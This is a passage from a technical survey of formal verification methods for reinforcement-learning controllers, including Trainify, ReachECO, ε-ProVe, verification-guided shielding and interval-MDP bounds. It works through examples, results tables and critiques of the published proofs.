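The mountain car illustrates step 3. In one time step, the position changes from p to p + v and the velocity from v to v + a − 0.0025 cos(3p), where a is the action. For the cell [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02] and a = 0.001, the new position lies between 0 and 0.22 and the new velocity between about −0.0015 and 0.0189. On a grid with cells of this size, the box formed by these ranges overlaps two position intervals and two velocity intervals, so the cell gets four arrows.

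The proof is valid only if the box contains every successor. Trainify finds the sides of the box with SciPy, a library for numerical computation. Numerical optimisers can stop at a local maximum, which would make the box too small and could remove an arrow. The paper's version of this example gives a velocity range of −0.0035 to 0.0165, which does not follow from the paper's formula and leaves out some real successors.

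Jin and colleagues tested the tool on six control tasks, some with two network sizes. B1 and B2 are standard nonlinear systems with two variables, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm. The verification times are averages per round of the loop.

| Task | Property | Verification per round | Reward with Trainify | Reward with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | reaches the hilltop | 27–29 s | −112, −110 | −116, −111 |
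| Mountain car | is fast enough near position 0.2 | 6–7 s | as above | as above |
| Pendulum | stays within 90° | 1.2 s | −131 | −133 |
| CartPole | stays within limits for n steps | 54 min | 500 | 500 |
| B1 | reaches the target | 66–89 s | −120, −117 | −120, −118 |
| B1 | stays in the safe region | 4–5 s | as above | as above |
| B2 | reaches the target | 1.2–1.3 s | −29, −27 | −26, −24 |
| B2 | is safe until it reaches the target | 1.3–1.7 s | as above | as above |
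| Tora | stays within limits for n steps | 19–21 min | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Trainify eventually verified every property, and simulations of its controllers showed no violations. Ordinary training produced controllers that violated the CartPole property 12 times and the B2 target property 27 and 23 times. Trainify's controllers earned similar rewards, though slightly lower ones on B2. For CartPole and Tora, the property covers only a fixed number of steps.

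The paper gives the time per round but not the number of rounds or cells, so readers can't tell how much computation the tool needed in total.

### Which cells the loop can split, and whether it ends

To keep the number of cells down, Trainify halves a cell only in the dimensions that appear in the property. The CartPole property concerns the cart's position and the pole's angle, so a bad cell becomes four cells instead of sixteen. The cell widths for the two velocities keep the user's initial values.

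This can make the loop run forever. Suppose a car brakes as it approaches a wall, and the property mentions only its distance from the wall. If one cell covers all speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, the car stays in that cell as it slows down, and the model checker can treat it as moving at 10 m/s again after every step. In the finite model, the car can brake continuously and still hit the wall. Narrower distance cells never remove this path, and Trainify would not split the speeds.

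Trainify also leaves out the replay in step 3 of the original CEGAR. A counterexample starts from a cell, and Jin and colleagues found it hard to determine which exact initial state, if any, leads to the violation. The tool therefore splits the cell whether or not the counterexample is real. Jin and colleagues accept the extra rounds because finer cells can also improve the controller's performance. The original loop could stop when the replay confirmed a real fault. Without the replay, Trainify keeps splitting and retraining if no controller can satisfy the property. The paper doesn't prove termination, and a general proof is impossible without further conditions.

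For large models, the tool can merge all cells that agree in the dimensions that the property refers to before it runs the model checker. Merging doesn't affect the result if the property only requires a condition to always hold, since the merged model contains the same reachable values. But merging can fail if the property requires the system to eventually reach a goal. For example, the mountain car rolls left and then right through the same positions, so a model without velocities contains an endless loop between them.

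Finer cells lengthen training because the network has to learn actions for more inputs, the tool has to look up a cell at every step, and each refinement leads to another round of training. A round took 3% longer than ordinary training on the mountain car, 85% longer on Tora with the smaller network, and 107% longer on Tora with the larger one. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) presents a rival framework that uses verification results to shape the reward. According to the paper, Trainify's verification should be faster, but the rival framework needed fewer training steps on most tasks.

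Coarse cells make a controller less sensitive to noise, because a slightly wrong measurement often falls into the same cell and leads to the same action. Refinement gradually removes this benefit by making the cells smaller. When Jin and colleagues added random noise to the observed states, the reward of Trainify's controllers fell more slowly than that of ordinary ones, as long as the noise was moderate.

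### Repairing the actions and keeping the cells

Retraining can change the policy everywhere, including in cells that caused no trouble. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that instead repairs a finished controller until it passes verification. It keeps the partition and changes the actions in a few cells.

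The controllers are made of small lookup tables, which gradient descent can train like a neural network. A controller first compares each variable with a list of thresholds, which partition the state space into cells. In the cruise-control benchmark, 81 evenly spaced thresholds for each of two variables give 6,724 cells. The repair adds a small circuit that recognises the affected cells and corrects the action there.

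ReachECO starts with forward reachability analysis, using its own version of BBReach, a tool from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022). It encloses the initial states in boxes and applies to each box the action of the cell that contains it. It then computes one enclosure for the states at the end of the control period and another for all states in between. If the new box crosses a cell boundary, the algorithm cuts it there.

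Unlike Trainify's model, this analysis keeps track of which part of a cell the system can occupy. In the one-dimensional example, the safe-cell computation found no safe cells on the grid of width 2. A box-based analysis can start from [0, 3), split into [0, 2) and [2, 3). These boxes lead to [1.2, 2.2) and [2.2, 2.7), which are both inside [0, 3), so the system never leaves this set and stays safe. ReachECO does merge boxes that fall into the same cell, because their number would otherwise grow too fast. If a merged box appears to fail, ReachECO repeats the step without merging to check whether the failure remains.

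### Going back to the last useful moment

When a box leads to a violation, ReachECO looks for other actions. The search is a game in which the algorithm must find an action that keeps the box safe for one step, then a safe action for every box that can result, and so on for h steps. At first h is 1. If the search fails, the algorithm goes back to the preceding box and requires h + 1 safe steps from there.

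The cruise-control benchmark shows why this may take several attempts. Full braking changes the relative speed at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. If a car 20 metres behind another closes in at 60 m/s without braking, the gap shrinks to 14, 8 and then 2 metres at successive steps before the cars collide. The table shows what happens if the controller instead brakes fully starting at one of these points.

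| Gap when braking starts | Gap after each further 0.1 s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | – | collision in the first step |
| 8 m | 2.5 m | collision in the second step |
| 14 m | 8.5, 4, 0.5 m | collision in the fourth step |
| 20 m | 14.5, 10, 6.5, 4, 2.5, 2 m | the gap stops shrinking at 2 m |

The algorithm first tries braking at 2 metres, then at 8 and then at 14. From 14 metres it requires only three safe steps and finds them, so it accepts this repair. Forward analysis then finds the collision in the fourth step, and the search goes back further, to 20 metres.

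ReachECO would avoid the detour if it were given the losing set. This set contains every state from which no available action can prevent a later violation, so it is everything outside the safe region. Here, a car closing in at speed v is in the losing set if the gap is at most v²/200, or 18 metres at 60 m/s. With this formula, ReachECO would reject the step from 20 to 14 metres at once and look for another action at 20 metres.

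Such a formula is rarely available, and computing the losing set exactly is undecidable for general hybrid systems. ReachECO therefore builds part of the losing set during the search, starting from the unsafe states. It adds a box if every available action leads entirely into the part already known, and then also tries to certify the whole surrounding cell.

A search can fail for a box even when some of its states can be saved. For a box from 17 to 19 metres at 60 m/s, no action saves every state, but braking saves those above 18 metres. ReachECO must not add this box to the losing set, which must contain only states that cannot be saved. As the known part of this set grows, the algorithm detects losing moves earlier and needs fewer deep searches.

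### When two repairs meet in one cell

Each cell has only one action, so separate repairs can conflict. For example, a car may be heading straight for an obstacle while one cell covers both sides of the lane. To avoid the obstacle, the car needs to steer left if its state is in a box on the left, and right if its state is in a box on the right.

ReachECO passes all the safe continuations it found for each failing box to CP-SAT, a constraint solver. The solver looks for an assignment of one action to each cell that lets every box follow at least one of its safe continuations, preferring actions close to the original ones. If no such assignment exists, ReachECO goes back a step for some of the conflicting boxes, because an earlier turn may take the car into different cells, where the two repairs no longer interfere.

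A repair that starts at time zero cannot move earlier. ReachECO never discards these repairs and returns "unknown" if they conflict with one another or if a box at time zero has no safe continuation.

A conflict also shows where a finer partition could help, because a cut down the middle of the lane would give the box on each side its own action. ReachECO does not make such cuts.

### The conditions on the three theorems

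Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound. If it returns a controller, no run from the initial set becomes unsafe within the chosen number of steps T, even between control steps. If all newly reached states already lie in the previous set, the guarantee has no time limit.

The proof requires enclosures that contain every real successor, so it depends on the model and on the formulas for each benchmark. Kresse and colleagues derived the formulas for the states between control steps with help from generative AI and then reviewed them. After every repair, ReachECO must repeat the analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal.

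The termination theorem assumes finitely many initial boxes, cells, repair actions and steps, and a solver that finds a joint repair whenever one exists. Termination follows because each new repair rules out the controller that caused the failure, and only finitely many controllers are possible. In the Car2D benchmark, however, each of 40,000 cells can keep its action or take one of eight others, which allows 9^40,000 controllers, a number with about 38,000 digits. ReachECO may also terminate with "unknown".

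ReachECO's completeness theorem requires the search to try every action at every step. ReachECO then returns a safe controller if some assignment of actions to the existing cells passes the unmerged analysis from all initial boxes without touching the final version of the known losing set. The experiments tried only a few actions. A weaker version of the theorem covers this case if the search includes the actions of at least one controller that works. Neither version guarantees a controller if the cells are too coarse for any assignment to pass.

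### Results on three benchmarks

The cruise-control benchmark is called ACC. In Docking2D, a spacecraft has to approach a docking point and slow down as it gets closer. In Car2D, a car steers around two obstacles on its way to a goal.

| | ACC | Docking2D | Car2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cells | 6,724 | 689 million | 40,000 |
| Controllers | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unsafe test runs before repair | 12–33% | 0%, 0% and 24% | 0% |
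| Cells changed | 153 on average | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 39 |
| Time for verification and repair | 19 s on average | 15, 23 and 65 min | 42 s |
| Guarantee | unlimited time | until docking | on the way to the goal |

On ACC, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because the repaired controllers no longer received the large penalty for collisions. The initial set covered about 96% of the safe states in which the cars approach each other and are less than 100 metres apart.

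Prior knowledge greatly reduced the running time. With gaps of up to 30 metres, repair took 163 seconds on average if ReachECO did not extend the losing set, and 29 seconds if it did. It took 11 seconds with a losing set computed in advance, and 3 seconds with the exact formula. The search had 11 actions to choose from in all these runs.

For gaps of up to 100 metres, some searches had to look at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions at each step, 11 steps allow about 285 billion sequences, too many to explore without the exact formula. The 19 seconds in the table come from a version that tried only full braking. That version depended on a person's hint that braking is the right response.

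Kresse and colleagues also compared ReachECO with retraining on the failures that BBReach found, giving both methods the exact losing set. Retraining produced a verified controller in 25 seconds but changed the action in 97% of states, while ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed it in 8%. Another method, STLGym, rewards the agent for keeping its distance and does not need the losing set. None of its five controllers avoided all collisions in simulation.

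For Docking2D, the researchers used a simple backup controller that steers towards the docking point to suggest repair actions. The second controller passed without changes, although 4.4% of its runs from a wider circle of starting points were unsafe. Those unsafe runs began outside the initial set, so the certificate does not rule them out.

The Car2D controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Simulated runs hardly ever visit some of the 39 repaired cells. These cells may contain a rare danger that the simulations missed, or the enclosures may have been too wide. ReachECO changes the action in either case, so a successful repair does not show whether the original controller was unsafe.

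## Splitting the state space to verify a trained neural policy

Unlike Trainify's controllers, most neural policies read the exact state, so an algorithm that verifies them after training has to split the state space into cells itself. The easiest version of the task is to check, one decision at a time, whether the policy ever picks a forbidden action in a given box of states. Checking a whole run also requires a model of where each action leads.

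### Bounding a network's output over a box

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and usually applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that a tiny braking network reads a number x, from 0 for a clear road to 1 for a very close obstacle. It computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.2

and brakes if y is positive. We want to know whether it brakes for every x from 0 to 1.

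Interval arithmetic sends the whole range through the network at once. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.3 and 1.2. This leaves the box undecided, although the real range of y is 0.2 to 0.7. The bound is loose because it combines the first term's value at x = 0 with the second term's value at x = 1.

Splitting the box at 0.5 solves the problem. In the left half, the second term is always zero, so y is at least 0.2. In the right half, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so y is again at least 0.2. The network therefore brakes for every x in the range, including values nobody has tried.

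Linear bounds can avoid the split. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). Here the upper bound is ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5x, so y ≥ 0.5x + 0.2, which is positive on the whole box. Linear bounds take more computation per box but usually require fewer boxes.

Linear bounds can also show which part of a box has a property, which is how *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses them. Suppose the constant in the example is −0.3 instead of 0.2, so that the network brakes only if x is above 0.3. The lower bound 0.5x − 0.3 proves that it brakes above 0.6, and the upper bound x − 0.3 proves that it doesn't brake below 0.3, so only the part between 0.3 and 0.6 still needs splitting.

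No bound could prove that this second network takes a single action over the whole range, because it takes one action in part of the range and the other action in the rest. Repeated splitting narrows the undecided region around the boundary between the two actions. In one dimension this leaves one small undecided box, but in several dimensions undecided boxes cover the entire boundary. Algorithms therefore stop splitting at a minimum box size and, to stay sound, must treat the remaining boxes as unsafe.

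### Counting and listing unsafe inputs

Verifiers such as Marabou can decide exactly whether a box contains an input that violates a property, but the problem is NP-complete. The answer is also only yes or no, so a network that violates the property in a tiny corner of the space gets the same result as one that violates it in half the space.

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore ask how many inputs violate the property. Their exact algorithm uses a verifier to check whether each box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If a box contains both, the algorithm halves it and checks each half. Once every box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the algorithm adds up the sizes of the unsafe ones. In their example, two inputs each run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and 8,951 of the 10,201 possible combinations (87.7%) violate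 the property.

The counting problem is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof turns any logical formula of a certain standard form into a network whose violating inputs correspond one-to-one with the ways of making the formula true. A fast method for counting violations would therefore also count the solutions of all such formulas quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

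Listing the safe regions is at least as hard as computing their total size, since adding up the sizes in a complete list gives the total. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) call this task AllDNN-Verification and approximate it with an algorithm called ε-ProVe. The algorithm draws n random points from a box in the state space and runs the network on each. It lists the box as safe if all the points satisfy the property and as unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on each part, down to a minimum size.

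The reasoning is the same as for the bouncing ball's million episodes. If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the probability that 3,500 independent points all miss the unsafe part is below 0.995^3500, or about 1 in 40 million. If n independent points are all safe, then at least a fraction R of the box is safe with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. With R = 99.5% and n = 3,500, the confidence that this holds for 10,000 boxes at once is still above 99.9%.

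The table shows some of the results. The two-input networks were small enough for an exact count. For the others, the reference value is an estimate from a million random inputs. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and a standard test for verifiers.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share listed as safe | Reference share | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model 20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact, 234 min) | 0.4 s |
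| Small model 56 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% (exact, 196 min) | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 61 s |
| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | 76 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 27 s |

The best rule for choosing cuts picks the dimension and position that best separate safe samples from violating ones. For the ACAS Xu network in the table, cutting along a random dimension produced 22,853 boxes instead of 2,462 and took almost ten times as long.

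### What the percentages guarantee

The safety guarantee covers most of each box's volume, but not necessarily every state in it. Marzari and colleagues checked all 252 safe boxes of another small network with an exact method. They found no violations in 250 boxes, and violations in 0.031% and 0.049% of the other two. Both rates are well below the permitted limit, which is 0.5% when R = 99.5%, although their supplement gives it as 0.05%.

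The algorithm samples each box evenly, so it may rarely test the states a trained policy visits most often, as with the random player in the bouncing ball example.

A second guarantee sets a lower bound on how much of the safe area the algorithm finds. If boxes with sides of at least kε can fill the safe area exactly, where ε is the minimum side length, the list covers at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it in d dimensions. For k = 10 this is 64% in two dimensions but only 0.7% in 22. The theorem also assumes that ε^d is greater than 1 − R. With R = 99.5%, every box would have to fill more than 0.5% of the space, so a list could contain at most 199 boxes. All five lists in the table are longer, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, and the evidence that they miss only a few percent of the safe area is experimental.

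ε-ProVe can also produce so many small boxes that it runs out of memory. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, address this with many randomised decision trees, each of which divides the space differently. Their method, RF-ProVe, collects the boxes that contain only samples with the desired property. If a box has too few samples for the statistical guarantee, the method draws new ones inside it and discards the box if any of them fails. The boxes may overlap, which helps to keep their number small. The guarantee is still statistical, and the researchers argue that methods with a full proof have trouble scaling.

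### Turning the unsafe boxes into a shield

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the boxes to save computation while a policy is running. Their shield would otherwise have to check every decision, although most are harmless. It can stay off in regions where a verifier has already proved that the policy behaves correctly.

One of the two test problems is Particle World, in which an agent moves around a plane with obstacles, taking each step in one of four directions. The agent's network has eight inputs: the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction, the agent's position and the target's position. The property to be verified forbids a step longer than the distance to the nearest obstacle in the direction of movement.

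The researchers trained more than 250 agents. The best five reached the target in 91% to 97% of cases and had no collisions in 100 trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for each of them. In another experiment, the same five policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. If these rates are per episode, 100 trials could easily have produced no collisions. For example, a policy that collides in 0.33% of episodes has a 72% chance of completing 100 episodes without a collision.

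The method has five steps:

1. ε-ProVe divides the inputs into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that are unsafe.
2. Marabou checks every probably safe box. If it finds a violation, the box moves to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes, of which Particle World has about 60,000 on average. The merged regions may include some safe states, which costs time but doesn't affect safety.
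4. A solver can turn the regions into a logical formula. This made the online check slightly slower, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.
5. While the policy runs, the program checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region and calls the shield only if it does.

For Particle World, the first step took four to eight minutes and the second about two hours on average, on a cluster with 160 processors. The other steps took a few minutes at most. In the second test problem, Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way using seven distance readings. The table gives the range over five policies for each problem. The overhead is the computing time relative to the same policy without a shield.

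| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead with the shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Share of steps with the guided shield on | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Overhead with the guided shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Time saved | 41% to 65% | 21% to 71% |
| Formal check of the safe boxes | yes | no |

In Particle World, the permanent shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so the guided shield is still on much more often than necessary. This happens because a box counts as unsafe if it contains even one bad input, and clustering then adds more safe states to the unsafe regions.

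The formal guarantee applies only to Particle World. To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step for Mapless Navigation and relied on the samples, so the shield may be off in some states where the policy is wrong. The robot can also hit an obstacle that lies between two of its distance readings.

Two details also affect the proof for Particle World. The researchers usually counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a certain margin, so a box may pass even though a forbidden action narrowly wins somewhere in it. They also limited each Marabou query to three hours. Their published algorithm removes a box from the safe list only when Marabou finds a violation, but a sound version must also remove boxes whose queries time out.

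### Why safe decisions can lead to a crash

The property in Particle World concerns only the next step, which is enough to prevent collisions because the agent has no momentum and can take an arbitrarily short step. The car from the symbolic-execution example has momentum, so it can pass a one-second check even when it is already too late to stop.

Suppose that this car, which loses 2 m/s for every second of braking, is 30 metres from the wall and moves at 9 m/s. The policy coasts whenever that doesn't cause a crash within the next second:

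| Distance | Distance covered by coasting | Allowed? | Can the car still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 9 m | yes | yes |
| 21 m | 9 m | yes | yes, barely |
| 12 m | 9 m | yes | no |
| 3 m | 9 m | no | no |

The policy's second decision makes the crash unavoidable, but checking each decision separately finds nothing wrong until two seconds later. A shield that turns on only at 3 metres cannot help, because the car covers 8 metres in the next second even while braking.

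To rule this out, the property must also require that the next state belongs to the safe region, which is the forward invariance that shields rely on. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) lists violations of this stronger condition and uses them to train a function that describes the safe region. One can also follow the policy for several steps and check which states it reaches.

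### Following a policy for k steps

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute an upper bound on the probability that a policy fails within k steps. Their policies always choose the same action in a given state, but the hardware is unreliable. In the experiments, each action has a 20% chance of being "sticky", which means that the system carries it out twice. The method, MOSAIC, needs a model of how each action changes the state. It works as follows:

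1. Start with a box of possible initial states.
2. Split the box according to the policy's action. For each action a, add a layer to the network whose output is negative if the policy picks a and positive if it doesn't. If the upper bound over a box is below zero, the policy always picks a there. If the lower bound is above zero, it never does. Otherwise, halve the box and try again.
3. For each piece, use interval arithmetic to compute one box that encloses the successors after a normal action and another for a sticky action. The first has a probability of 0.8 and the second of 0.2.
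4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new boxes until k steps are complete. A branch ends early if its box touches a failure state.

The result is an MDP whose states are boxes. In each box, an imagined opponent chooses the piece that contains the system, and the fault probabilities then determine the next box. A model checker computes the highest failure probability the opponent can achieve. The real system is always in one of the pieces, so its failure probability cannot exceed this value.

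Unlike grid cells, these boxes can overlap, and they cover only the states that the policy may reach. Step 2 leaves some boxes undecided along slanted boundaries between actions. The model must allow both actions in those boxes for the proof to hold.

If the bound for an initial box is too high, MOSAIC splits the box and repeats the calculation for each part. Bacci and Parker tested this on a pendulum with two variables and a cart-pole with four. They checked each for seven steps, although the agents had trained in episodes of up to 1,000. The pendulum's model grew from about 160,000 abstract states to about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the analysis took about 50 minutes. The cart-pole's model had up to 75,000 abstract states and took about 30 minutes. For some starting regions of the pendulum, the upper bound was zero, so the policy cannot fail from there within seven steps.

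### Policies that choose at random

Some policies assign a probability to each action instead of choosing one, for example to avoid being predictable to an opponent. Splitting the state space by action doesn't work for these policies, because they may take any action in any state, and the probabilities can change from one point to the next. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with interval MDPs.

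An interval MDP has finitely many states, each with finitely many choices. For every state C, choice j and next state C′, it gives either a probability of zero or an interval [l, u] with 0 < l ≤ u ≤ 1. The actual probabilities can be any numbers within these intervals that add up to one. Here the states are again boxes or similar shapes, and each choice j stands for one piece of C.

The highest probability of failure can be computed backwards from the last step. Let V₀(C) be 1 if C contains a failure state and 0 otherwise. For boxes without failure states,

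Vₖ(C) = the maximum over all choices j and all permitted probabilities p of Σ p(C′) · Vₖ₋₁(C′),

and for boxes with a failure state, Vₖ(C) is always 1. The bounding theorem then says that for every real state s in C,

Pr(failure within k steps from s) ≤ Vₖ(C).

The proof proceeds one step at a time. With no steps left, the claim holds because a box counts as failed if any of its states is a failure. With k steps left, s lies in one of the pieces, and the policy's real probabilities at s are among the permitted ones. Each action leads to a state inside the computed successor box, where the bound already holds for k − 1 steps. The maximum therefore cannot be lower than the real value. (The published proof instead picks the upper limit of every interval at once. These limits can add up to more than one, but the theorem holds with the real probabilities.)

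### One cell split into two

Suppose a robot stands on a platform 2 metres long. At each step, it either moves forward by 1 metre or waits. Under its policy, it moves forward with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 in the first metre, and between 0.05 and 0.1 in the second, where moving forward would take it off the end.

| Cell | Probability of moving forward | Forward leads to | Bound for one step | Bound for two steps |
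|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2), before the split | 0.05 to 0.9 | [1, 3), counts as failure | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| [0, 1), after the split | 0.8 to 0.9 | [1, 2) | 0 | 0.09 |
| [1, 2), after the split | 0.05 to 0.1 | [2, 3), failure | 0.1 | 0.19 |

Before the split, the model combines the high probability of moving forward in the first metre with the danger of falling when moving forward in the second. This gives an upper bound of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 on the probability of falling within two steps. After the split, a robot in the first metre must move forward twice to fall, so the bound there is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the second metre it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The larger of these is the bound for the whole platform, which drops from 0.99 to 0.19 although the policy has not changed.

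Bacci and Parker keep splitting a cell until its spread is below a threshold φ. The spread is the largest difference between the upper and lower probability of any action in the cell. In the example, the spread is 0.85 before the split and at most 0.1 after it.

To find the limits on each action's probability, the method first bounds the network's raw score for each action by solving mixed-integer linear programs. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. Suppose the score for moving forward lies between 0 and 2 and the score for waiting between 0 and 1. The upper limit on the probability of moving uses the scores 2 and 0, which gives e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. The lower limit uses 0 and 1, which gives 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. These limits are valid but may be too wide, because the extreme scores may occur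 in different states.

Solving these programs takes time, so the method first samples 1,000 states in the cell. If their probabilities differ by more than φ, it immediately splits the cell where the split best separates high probabilities from low ones. Otherwise, it computes the exact score limits, so an unlucky sample cannot make the cell seem more uniform than it is.

The threshold φ applies to how much the policy varies within a cell, not to how dangerous the cell is. The method may therefore split a harmless region where the policy varies a lot, or keep a large cell where the policy is uniform but only one corner is dangerous. The second problem occurred with the bouncing ball, where even φ = 0.1 left large rectangles that overlapped the unsafe states.

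### Results and limits

The 2022 experiments used three problems. In this version of the bouncing ball, the ball starts at a height of 5 to 9 metres and loses 10% of its energy at each bounce. In the cruise-control problem, a car that can accelerate or brake by 1 m/s² follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s. In the third problem, a pendulum starts almost upright and the controller has three actions to choose from.

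Besides rectangles, Bacci and Parker tested octagons, which can follow some slanted boundaries, and more general shapes. They also tested a shortcut that merges a new abstract state into an earlier one that completely contains it. The table shows some of the results.

| Problem | Steps | Shape, φ | Shortcut | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, start speed −0.1 to 0 m/s | 20 | rectangles, 0.1 | yes | 411 | 0 | 1 min |
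| Ball, start speed −1 to 1 m/s | 20 | rectangles, 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 min |
| | 20 | rectangles, 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 min |
| | 20 | octagons, 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles, 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 min |
| | 7 | octagons, 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 min |
| | 7 | octagons, 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles, 0.5 | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 min |

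The second, third and fourth rows are for the same policy and starting states. The analysis with octagons proves that the policy's real failure probability within 20 steps is zero, but the bound with rectangles and the shortcut was 63%. Like a spurious counterexample, a high bound can therefore result from the shape of the cells rather than any real risk. More general shapes did not always help. For cruise control, shapes fitted to the policy's decision boundaries gave bounds of 47% and 53% with the shortcut, probably because they grouped large areas that then overlapped the unsafe states.

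The guarantee covers every initial state but only a limited number of steps, so a low failure bound for k steps doesn't mean that the system is in the safe region. In the cruise-control problem, the follower may start 3 metres behind the other car at 32 m/s, closing in at 4 m/s. Even if it brakes from the start, it would need a gap of 8 metres to match the other car's speed in time, so it hits the car after about 0.84 seconds. The bound of 3.1% covers this starting state too, which is possible only if the seven steps end before the collision.

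Longer horizons quickly become impractical to verify, because each abstract state can split into several pieces and each piece can lead to several new states. If the number of new states grows fivefold at each step, the sixth step adds 15,625, roughly the size of the pendulum's model, and the seventh adds 78,125. The horizons in the table are typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could verify within three hours. For the pendulum, smaller values of φ and other shapes exceeded this limit even at six steps. Most of the time went into building the abstraction, so solving the finished interval MDP faster would hardly help.

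## Finite models learned from trajectories

To follow a policy for several steps, Bacci and Parker need equations that describe where each action leads. Often only recordings of the system in operation are available. An algorithm can still build a finite model from these by grouping similar states and counting how often each action leads from one group to another. This introduces errors because states in the same group may behave differently, and counts from a limited number of runs give only approximate probabilities.

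*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin et al., 2023) presents CASTLE, a method that learns both the groups of states and the transitions between them. CASTLE starts without equations or a grid, but it needs recorded runs of an existing agent, some of which must reach the goal.

### From recorded runs to an automaton

In the recordings, every state is a list of real numbers and no state occurs twice. A model with a separate state for each observation would have 210,000 to 560,000 states, depending on the task. CASTLE reduces this number in four steps:

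1. **Dimensionality reduction.** Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the directions in the state space that best predict which action the agent took, and CASTLE keeps only those. Alternatively, a person proposes a few features and trains small decision trees to predict the action from them. If these trees are about as accurate as trees that use the whole state, the features are considered sufficient. Systems with few variables skip this step.
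2. **Clustering.** The k-means algorithm places k centres among the recorded states and moves them until the states lie close to their nearest centre. Each cluster is a cell that contains all points nearest to one centre.
3. **Labelling.** Each state receives the number of its cluster, and states that end a run are also labelled "goal" or "bad". The starting states all share the label "init". For the mountain car, "bad" means that the car has used up its 200 steps.
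4. **Automata learning.** An algorithm called IOALERGIA turns the labelled runs into an MDP.

IOALERGIA first arranges the runs in a tree. Runs that begin with the same labels and actions share a branch, and each branch records how many runs followed it. The algorithm then merges nodes whose recorded futures are statistically similar. Merging a later node with an earlier one creates a loop, so the model can also describe runs longer than those recorded. Finally, it divides the counts by their totals to get probabilities.

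A cluster can correspond to several states of the MDP. Suppose a pendulum enters the same cluster from the left in some runs and from the right in others. If the two groups of runs continue differently, IOALERGIA keeps a separate state for each group. This is why 128 clusters gave 213 model states for the cart-pole.

The similarity test can also merge nodes that should stay separate. In its usual form, it treats two frequencies as different only if the gap between them exceeds

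(1/√n + 1/√m) · √(½ ln(2/ε)),

where n and m are the numbers of visits to the two nodes. Tappler and colleagues set ε to 0.005. With 100 visits to each node, the gap must exceed 0.35, so the test can merge a node that never leads directly to failure with one that does so 30% of the time. With 1,000 visits to each, the gap must still exceed 0.11.

### A model checker proposes the next runs

The recordings cover only what the original agent did, so the model may be wrong about other behaviour. In its active phase, CASTLE gives the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the policy with the highest probability of reaching a goal state. CASTLE runs this policy in the real environment for 50 episodes, adds the new runs to the data and relearns the model. It repeats this 15 to 25 times.

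To run the policy, CASTLE must track which model state the system is in, but an inaccurate model may have no transition that matches the one observed. CASTLE therefore keeps a belief, a list of up to four possible model states with a probability for each. After every step, it replaces these states with the successors that the model allows and gives more weight to those whose cluster centres are close to the real state. It then picks an action at random according to these weights. If the belief assigns 70% to states where the policy accelerates and 30% to states where it brakes, the system accelerates with a probability of 70%.

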